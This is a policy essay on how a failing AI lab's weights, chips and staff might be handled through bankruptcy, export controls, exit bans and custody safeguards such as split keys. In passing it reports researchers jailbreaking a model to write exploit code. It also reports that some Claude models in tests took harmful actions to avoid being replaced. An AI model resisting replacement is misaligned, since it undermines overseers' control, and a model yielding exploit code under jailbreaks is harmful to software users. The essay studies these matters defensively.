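**Staff departures.** Halden's employees own shares, which are probably worthless because shareholders are paid last. Unpaid wages have priority only up to $17,150 per person. Since 2005 the law has also restricted retention bonuses for a bankrupt company's executives. The company has to show, among other things, that the executive has a genuine job offer elsewhere, which would be easy enough in AI. A judge has more freedom to approve bonuses for ordinary staff, and the first ones should go to the few people who can move or delete the weights.

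**Auction.** The likeliest bidders are Halden's competitors, who want to inspect what they're buying. They can test a model through a remote connection without getting a copy of the weights. Training methods are harder to show safely, because losing bidders will remember them. Lenders whose loans to Halden are secured on the weights may also bid by cancelling debt instead of paying cash. A bank or investment fund could then end up owning a frontier model it never planned to run.

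At closing, Halden sends the buyer a copy of the weights and then has to delete its own, along with backups, test versions and any copies held by outside evaluators. Many of the engineers who knew where those copies were have left. The estate then pays its creditors and closes down, so if a stray copy turns up a year later, there may be nobody left to sue. An appeal usually can't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

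If Halden can't find a lender or a buyer, the judge may convert the case to Chapter 7, a liquidation. A trustee, usually a lawyer or an accountant, then takes over from the managers and may receive the encryption keys but have no one who can explain them.

### When the best price comes from the wrong buyer

Outside bankruptcy, a lab's directors can turn down an offer because they think the bidder is dangerous. In Chapter 11, their main task is to get as much as they can for the creditors. They have a little room, because the standard wording lets a seller accept a "higher or otherwise better" offer, as Character.AI could, and judges let sellers consider factors such as whether a bidder can really pay. But if Halden refused $5 billion from an unreliable buyer and took $3 billion from a careful one, its creditors would lose $2 billion and would object. If it deleted the unreleased model for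 safety reasons, they would lose everything the model could have sold for.

Bankruptcy law gives Halden little reason to do either, so the reason has to come from another law. The most obvious one covers foreign buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review a foreign takeover, negotiate conditions and ask the president to block it.

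The best precedent is A123 Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that made lithium-ion batteries for cars, power grids and the armed forces. The US government had awarded it a grant of up to $249 million before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. The American company Johnson Controls made the opening bid, but Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, won the auction in December with $256.6 million. Wanxiang had also lent A123 money to keep it running during the case, before the US government had approved the sale.

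The parties took the defence business out of the deal, and Navitas Systems, an American company, bought that business for $2.25 million, less than 1 percent of the total proceeds. The bankruptcy judge approved both sales in December, and CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase at the end of January 2013. The process took about three and a half months.

Creditors did well out of this, and the army kept an American supplier. Critics in Congress and elsewhere complained that civilian and military customers used much of the same battery technology, so selling the civilian business to China transferred it anyway. They had a point, and it is stronger for AI, because the same model weights can be used to write marketing copy or to look for flaws in military software. The estate could instead sell the brand, the customers and the released models while holding back the unreleased one, but that would cost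 the creditors much more than $2.25 million.

CFIUS is also limited because many filings are voluntary. Floyd (2025) argues in *Take the Money and Run* that an American company selling all its assets has little incentive to file, because the foreign buyer bears the penalties if the government later finds a security problem. He proposes letting the government take back the seller's profit. A bankruptcy estate would be an even harder case, since it pays out the money and then ceases to exist.

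Filing is compulsory for some deals involving technology that needs an export licence, so whether a lab must file may depend on whether the government controls the export of its model. In June 2026, the government applied export law to one named model, Claude Fable 5. Export law still applies to the weights after a sale, whoever owns them.

Timing probably discourages foreign bidders more than the filing requirement does. According to Floyd, a full CFIUS review takes 45 to 105 days or longer, and a lab that burns $1 billion a month can't easily wait. An American bidder could win with a lower bid because it can close sooner. But CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers. An American shell company with a hidden foreign backer should count as foreign if the backer is discovered, but Character.AI's attempt to keep a backer's name confidential shows that a court may know little about a backer at first.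 Neither CFIUS nor ordinary export law clearly stops an American buyer with no foreign backer from publishing the weights right after the sale closes.

### Guards, waste oil and the power to order deletion

During a bankruptcy, the automatic stay restrains creditors but does not stop government regulators from enforcing laws that protect public safety. Regulators generally can't use this exception to collect money. Congress extended the exception to the international inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no similar body exists for AI.

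A regulator could use this exception to have a model destroyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms developed with users' pictures, and it could seek a similar order against a bankrupt company. The company would still have to have broken a law, because the exception only lets regulators use powers they already have. Few existing laws forbid owning a dangerous model.

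A trustee may also want to abandon property that costs more to keep than it would sell for. The Supreme Court limited that option in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company, had a site in New York with more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers. Its trustee couldn't sell the site and got permission to abandon it. He then dismissed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and the state spent about $2.5 million cleaning it up.

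The court held, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A footnote narrowed the rule to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm".

Halden's trustee could be in much the same position with a model that no lawful buyer wants. The cheapest option would be to stop paying to protect it. *Midlantic* might prevent this, but only if some safety law applies to the weights. California's frontier AI law of 2025 might qualify. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A court might decide that this requirement isn't specific enough, or that a file on an encrypted drive poses no imminent harm.

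Even a clear victory under *Midlantic* would only stop a trustee from abandoning the assets. It would not prevent a sale or provide money to protect the assets if the estate had none. In Quanta's case, the public paid for most of the protection.

### What lenders can do with the chips

Halden rents most of its chips, so they never enter the estate. The provider has to wait while Halden decides whether to keep the contract. To keep it, Halden must pay its arrears. If Halden gives it up, the provider can rent the chips to another customer.

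The cluster that Halden bought with borrowed money is different. Loans secured on AI chips became common after August 2023, when the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia hardware. If a borrower defaults, the lender may normally repossess the chips, provided it does so peacefully, and sell them on commercially reasonable terms. The standard for the sale is meant to get a fair price and doesn't cover what the buyer will do with the chips.

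The bankruptcy stay delays the lender's seizure of the chips, which lose value quickly. If the chips last four years, a $10 billion cluster loses about $550 million in value during an 80-day case. The lender can ask the judge either to make Halden pay for that loss or to let the lender take the chips at once. Some borrowers avoid this dispute by having a separate company buy the chips and lease them to the lab, so the chips never belong to the lab's estate.

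Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, works out what used chips are still good for. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from its memory, so he measures cost per petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of data read. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts, plus 30 percent for cooling and other overheads, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff and upkeep add 25 cents an hour. The chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second and manages about half of that in practice, and multiplying by 3.6 converts the rate to petabytes an hour:

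(0.7 × 1.3 × $0.08 + $0.25) ÷ (3.35 × 0.5 × 3.6) ≈ $0.054 per petabyte

A company that bought Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in 2026 has a cost of about $0.174, because it still has to recover the purchase price. By the same formula, a buyer who got nearly new GB300s from a lender at half price would have a cost of about $0.10 and could undercut everyone who had paid full price.

Lenders should therefore find lawful buyers for repossessed chips easily, at least when only one company has failed. If many borrowers failed together, lenders would be selling into a falling market and would have less reason to be choosy about buyers. Matsuoka thinks the chips due for delivery in 2028 and 2029 are the most exposed to losses.

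American export rules restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, including sales by a lender that has repossessed them. But prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips into China through other countries, and chips are harder to trace after several resales. Another cloud company would probably buy any large cluster. Small lots are more worrying, because four used servers can be enough to run a stolen model and such a sale would not attract attention.

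Weights in a chip's working memory disappear when the power goes off, but a copy may remain on the server's drives. This matters most if a cloud company goes bankrupt while its customers are solvent, because its lenders would then be seizing machines that had been running another company's models. The models would still belong to the customer, and encryption should protect them, but the customer would want to wipe the drives before a removal firm arrived.

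### How likely is a frontier lab to fail?

A lab can fail because it can't cover its ordinary costs or because of one enormous claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of how much damage an AI system might do.

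A company can't lose more than it has, so a start-up worth $12 billion that risks causing $20 billion of damage has no financial reason to prevent the last $8 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil had treated this as the main way liability fails to make AI companies careful, as had Trout in earlier work.

Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might be able to raise more money if their investors stayed calm. Both companies' valuations have changed a great deal since then.

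| Developer | Value in Trout's study | Later value | $20 billion as a share of the later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | 1% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $500 billion (October 2025) | 4% |
| Mistral | $6 billion | $14 billion (September 2025) | 143% |
| Thinking Machines | Not included | $12 billion (July 2025) | 167% |

Anthropic's figure is from the end of its first day on the stock market. It had just sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. xAI, valued at $80 billion in the study, is now part of SpaceX. A $20 billion claim alone would therefore be unlikely to bankrupt any of the five leading American developers, though it could bankrupt a smaller lab.

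These valuations overstate the leaders' safety. A high share price doesn't give a company the cash to pay a claim, and the disaster that led to the claim would also frighten investors and customers. These companies have also already agreed to pay very large bills. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, from SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. Sixteen months of that rent comes to $20 billion, and Anthropic has other contracts. A fall in revenue looks like a more probable cause of bankruptcy than a lawsuit.

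Matsuoka calculates that demand for AI output must roughly double every year for four years for new data centres to pay for themselves. He estimates a 25 percent chance of a crash between 2026 and 2030 in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. That estimate is his own judgement, and it concerns the companies that own data centres more than the labs that rent them. But a lab would find it much harder to raise money in a crash. Investors were already nervous in late 2026, when the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.

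OpenAI and Anthropic still look unlikely to go bankrupt in 2027. If either were failing, a cloud provider or a competitor would probably buy it, or hire most of its staff, before it reached bankruptcy court, unless several labs were failing at once. A smaller lab with a good model and one large backer is more likely to go bankrupt.

If people harmed by a model had sued its developer, bankruptcy would give their lawyers good reason to ask the judge to sell the model to the highest bidder. The automatic stay would halt the lawsuits, and the victims would join the other unsecured creditors, behind any lender with a loan secured by the weights or the chips. Their compensation would then depend on how much the estate could raise, and the model might be its most valuable asset.

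## Government orders that stop people and models from leaving: Manus and Claude Fable 5

A bankruptcy court can sell a lab's models, but it has little power to keep the models or their makers in the country. Governments have more power to do this, and in 2026 China and the United States used it on AI companies that were in no danger of failing. China barred the founders of the start-up Manus from leaving and made Meta give up the company. The United States ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

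### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out long tasks, such as sorting job applications, without a person directing each step. Manus ran on models that other companies had trained, so Butterfly Effect had no frontier weights to lose, and its value lay in its software and team.

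Manus first came under pressure from the United States. In April 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury reportedly looked into the deal. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, adds that a Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that the United States keeps from China.

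Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. According to the announcement, "Manus's exceptional talent will join Meta's team" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

### A summons to Beijing

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began investigating whether the sale of Manus to Meta had broken export law. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) points out that Meta had bought a team and its know-how rather than a conventional product, and that no country has settled whether a team counts as an export.

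In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC ordered the companies to undo the sale.

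By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and the earlier investors, including China's Tencent, had received their money. Meta maintained that the sale was lawful but did not fight the order. From the beginning of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that the founders were by then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it had to delete some of the data they had created since the sale. By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

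The separation came too late to contain much of Manus's know-how. Its staff had been able to work inside Meta for five months, and Meta's employees still knew what they had been told after the Manus accounts were closed in June. It is unclear how many of Manus's staff went back to the company, or what happened to any copies of its code at Meta.

The ban on the founders lasted about as long. In mid-August the government was planning to lift it, and Xiao told employees that he meant to return to Singapore soon, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The timing suggests that the ban worked mainly as leverage. The NDRC had no obvious way to command a Singaporean company with a Californian owner, but it could stop two people who had come to Beijing from leaving China, and officials prepared to let them go once Meta was giving the company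 up. Meta may also have complied because Chinese exporters spend heavily on its advertising. In any case, the method works only if founders accept an invitation to Beijing, and the next ones will know that they could be barred from leaving.

### From one case to a general rule

In late July China's State Council, its cabinet, published new rules on entering and leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other authorities stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens whose crimes abroad endanger national security face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving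 over national security* (2026) reported that the consultancy Trivium told clients the rules were another sign of how serious China is about keeping "key tech and technical knowledge" at home.

Article 4 matters for AI only if the technology rules cover AI. From June, officials talked privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In late July the commerce ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

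If China put AI agents under export control, the ministry could use Article 4 to keep in the country any engineer who explained the technology to a foreign buyer without approval. Such a control would have given officials a much clearer case against Manus than they had in March. It would also let them act before a sale, while the know-how is still in one place.

### Ninety minutes on a Friday evening

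The American case concerned a model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic put it on general sale on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against use in hacking. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

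At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by NewsTimes (2026). Lutnick backed the order with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

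Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a notice that lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he gave. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

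The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa use a model she had helped build.

The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company cut off all users because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

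| Dates in 2026 | Who could use the models without a licence | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | US citizens and permanent residents | None |
| 26 to 30 June | The same, plus foreign staff at Anthropic and at approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) | Approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| From 1 July | Anyone | The public (Fable 5) and selected organisations (Mythos 5) |

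Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June but kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, which could let it apply a similar order more narrowly next time.

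### Reasons and objections

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. He said that a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports this alongside Anthropic's very different account. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

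Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a flaw of that size would stop nearly all new frontier models. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

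Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, foreign hackers lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. Those were Anthropic's own tests, though, and a jailbreak that reveals a minor flaw today might lead someone to a worse one. But Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, was responsible for the technical assessment of models. Anthropic says researchers there tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

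An official who hears on a Friday that a hacking tool may be loose has some reason to stop distribution first and investigate afterwards. The failure to state how the order could be lifted is harder to defend. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had and what criteria he would use to lift the order. The order also invited suspicion because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order.

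The order also influenced other companies. That month, OpenAI agreed to release its next model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not come forward voluntarily.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers found the department's theory weakest when applied to ordinary customers, whom it affected most. A customer abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that in 2016 the department said potential access is not one because it does not reveal the technology. The department had also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software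 is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government would likely reply that access to a model can leak some of its ability through distillation, even though the weights are not transferred. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. The analogy fits the rule's wording better than the facts, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs distill its models.

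Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the suit.

When a lab fails, its weights matter much more than its customers, and the law on weights is firmer. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Sending the file abroad, or giving it to a foreign employee, looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does. But the department has no standing control on weights, because in May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the rule that would have created one. If a lab collapsed now, officials would have to write another urgent letter, and someone would have to be there to act on it.

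### What the orders could hold

Anthropic was easy to give orders to because it had lawyers available on a Friday evening, engineers who could disable a model within hours, and executives who feared prosecution and wanted to stay in business. A lab that had lost its staff might have nobody to receive an order. A bankruptcy trustee would receive it, but might not know which servers held copies of the weights. Cloud companies would probably be better recipients. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 on their own platforms, and each would still have managers and guards if Anthropic had none.

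Export law would also be of little use once somebody had posted a failed lab's weights online, because it exempts software that is already widely disseminated.

An exit ban stops a researcher from boarding a plane but not from sharing knowledge by phone, and some algorithmic insights are short enough to explain in one call. Klaus Fuchs met his Soviet contacts in New York and New Mexico, so a ban on leaving the United States would not have stopped him. Exit bans contain tacit knowledge better, because passing it on usually takes months of working side by side. That would favour banning a whole team from leaving while it is still in the country, whereas China barred two Manus founders from leaving when their team was already abroad.

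If the state breaks down, there may be no border guards to enforce a ban on leaving. A faction that seized a lab could also use such a ban to keep the researchers working for it. Other governments would then want the researchers to get out, and the ban would make that harder.

### Compulsion or payment

The main security argument for compulsion is speed. George Soros needed four months to pay his first emergency grants, and the Moscow science centre took about two years to open, whereas Anthropic had to act within 90 minutes. Open-weight models are about four months behind the leading ones, so help that takes months to arrive may protect nothing. Compulsion also works on people whom money does not sway, such as a researcher with a $100 million offer from a competitor or one who wants to leave out of conviction. It costs the treasury very little, while a fund to retain AI researchers could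 need $1 billion a year.

The burden falls instead on the people under the order, which affects how they behave. Someone has to tell the authorities where the copies of a model are and hand over the keys. Stopping researchers at the airport gives them a reason to say nothing, whereas paying them a retainer gives them a reason to help. The United States learned about the uranium at Ulba because the plant's director chose to mention it to a diplomat, which no American official could have ordered him to do.

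While the Moscow science centre was paying weapons scientists to stay in the 1990s, a 1996 Russian law let the state stop people who had seen its most secret material from going abroad for five years, and in some cases ten. Some of the scientists who stayed may have had no choice, which makes it harder still to tell how much the grants achieved. The law at least required the restriction to be in the scientist's employment contract, so people knew about it when they took the job. DeepMind's paid non-compete clauses are similar, but they restrict where people may work, not where they may live.

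Government orders seem better suited to controlling files and machines than people. An order not to copy or move a set of weights doesn't take away anyone's liberty, and a cloud company can carry it out without the lab's cooperation. Holding researchers against their will is much harder to justify, and would probably work less well than paying them to stay if it lasted more than a few weeks.

### The right to leave

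The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may limit this right for national security, but only by law and only when necessary. In 1999 the United Nations committee that oversees the treaty said that stopping people from leaving merely because they know state secrets fails this test. An AI researcher who knows a company's training methods would seem to have an even stronger claim to leave. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

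Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the new Chinese rules give officials more room to bar people arbitrarily and violate the right to leave. Amnesty International's *EU/China* (2026), a letter to the European Union, describes officials using vague national security grounds to keep human rights defenders and their relatives in the country. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous leak could answer part of this criticism by restricting the ban to a few named people, limiting it to weeks and letting a court review it. China's Article 4 is much broader, since it lets officials act when a violation "may" endanger technological security.

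### Who leaves next time

Exit bans may also drive away the next group of experts. Gordon expects Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the start. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders and investors who had relied on moving a company to Singapore later. Both judgements were made soon after the order, and founders who start abroad give up easy access to Chinese engineers. If both are right, though, the ban kept two founders in China for some months but led others to leave before they had built anything the government would want to keep.

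The American order risked a similar loss among foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that keeping foreign employees away from the weights could shut out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the problem that worries the government. He argues that over time it would also make recruiting abroad very hard for American labs.

Both effects would be worse at a lab in trouble. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, and if one of the last two custodians were a foreign national, an order like this could leave nobody able to move or delete the weights properly. Foreign engineers who could no longer do their jobs would also look for work elsewhere, and those on work visas who lost their jobs might soon have to leave the country. An order meant to keep a model from foreigners could therefore send abroad some of the people who built it. Lutnick seems to have seen part of the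 problem, since his letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again four days before he lifted the controls for everyone else.

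## Safeguards that could be prepared before a collapse

A lab that has started to fail may have nobody left who can carry out a government order or guard its weights, so it has to prepare while it is healthy. Some measures already exist, a few are in draft laws or treaties, and others are only ideas.

| Safeguard | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data, approval by two people | In use at Anthropic; hardware limits are in a draft standard |
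| Keys split among outside holders | A standard technique, only suggested for a failing lab |
| A custodian named in advance | Suggested |
| Deletion that outsiders check | Regulators have ordered deletion, but nobody can prove it is complete |
| Resolution plan | Compulsory for the largest banks, suggested for labs |
| Money reserved for a wind-down | Compulsory for dismantling nuclear power stations, only suggested for guarding a lab's weights |
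| Emergency shutdown order | A bill in the US House of Representatives |
| Chip registers and remote disabling | A draft treaty |
| Monitoring of former researchers | The same draft treaty |
| Pay for staying out of dangerous work | Tried with Soviet scientists, suggested for AI researchers |

### Existing plans assume that the lab survives

Most large developers publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and finds that developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities, to guard the weights better as capabilities grow, and to halt if their precautions fall short. The common elements don't include a plan for the developer's own failure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because some leave it unclear who has the authority to decide. Unclear authority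 would matter much more once managers had started to resign.

Government planning has a similar gap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers three emergencies the United States could face: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and a user who gets around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. None of them starts with a lab running out of money or staff. Some of the paper's recommendations would still help. For example, regular government interviews with lab employees would probably reveal that a lab was in trouble before its creditors went to court.

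In China, a national standards committee has issued guidance on AI emergencies that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law, which run from prevention to reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests policies for the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. It is mainly concerned with preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control, whereas a plan for a failed lab would respond to an emergency that had already begun.

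The reporting rules that Zhang and colleagues summarise wouldn't give much warning either, because they apply to safety and security incidents rather than to signs of financial trouble such as a missed payroll. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The European code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

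The companies' proposals for federal law focus on testing models and blocking unsafe releases. Anthropic's proposal (2026) would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which would at least require someone to report it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that most of what OpenAI's proposal needs to work "has yet to be built".

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that one reason for this neglect is that a company bears the whole cost of preparing for a crisis, while everybody benefits a little. The paper proposes a public registry where labs, cloud companies and government agencies would each file what they would do in scenarios written by an independent panel, what would trigger their response and what resources they had reserved. The registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps. Companies could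 also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

A bankrupt lab would be a good case to include in such a registry. The lab may expect its cloud provider to keep guarding the machines, while the provider plans to wipe them and rent them out again.

### Fewer copies and split keys

RAND recommended in 2024 that labs keep weights on a small number of closely watched systems. This advice is even more useful for a lab that may fail, because the people winding it up would have fewer copies to find. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 2 percent chance of overlooking any given copy of a model. The chance that they miss at least one is about 64 percent with 50 copies (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 10 percent with five.

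Keeping only a few copies of the weights works best for unreleased models, because a lab can't serve millions of customers from five copies. For released models, the lab could keep a register of every copy from the day training ends and store it with someone outside the lab. The register would help locate the copies once the engineers who know where they are have left.

Encryption helps because whoever guards the key no longer has to guard every drive. The lab can also split the key, so that no single person can use it or lose it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a neat way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives each holder one point on the line:

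(1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16)

Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. A holder with only one point can't work out the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any value. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, the lab uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

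If a lab needs shares from both of two holders to unlock its weights, and each holder has a 20 percent chance of being unreachable after a collapse, the lab has a 36 percent chance of being locked out. If any three of five holders are enough, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and a thief has to corrupt three people instead of two. These figures assume that the holders become unreachable independently, which would not be true of five colleagues who resign together. It would be better to spread the five shares among the lab, its cloud provider, an auditor, a government agency and a custodian named in advance.

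The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues already includes specially vetted custodians, but they work for the lab. An outside custodian would sign a contract while the lab is still stable, agreeing to take over the register of copies and seal the models if specified events occur, such as a missed payroll. Software companies have a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and gives it to customers if the company fails. A custodian for model weights would need only a share of the encryption key, and giving it a full copy would create another place to steal the weights from.

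Split keys protect weights only while they are in storage. When a model is running, its weights are in the chips' memory in usable form, and someone who controls the machines may be able to copy them. The scheme therefore works only if somebody switches the model off first.

### Deleting a model, and promising to keep it

If every stored copy of a model is encrypted with the same key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. If the key is split among several holders, witnesses can watch them destroy their shares, but can't rule out that someone made an unencrypted copy beforehand.

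A lab can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, because a lab with a hidden copy could behave exactly like a lab without one, and no technical fix is in sight. "Verified deletion" can therefore only mean that someone has verified the deletion of the copies on a list. A lab can, however, prove that it still has a file by answering random questions about the contents. An auditor checks the answers against a fingerprint of the file taken earlier.

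In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models in tests took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and, "most speculatively", models might have interests that matter morally. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

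*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, qualifies the company's promise to preserve model weights by allowing for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. But it also commits Anthropic to trying to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. That would conflict with the aims of a custodian who wanted to close the company down safely. Storing one copy would cost an estimated $100 a year or less, but somebody would have to guard it for decades on behalf of a company that could no longer pay.

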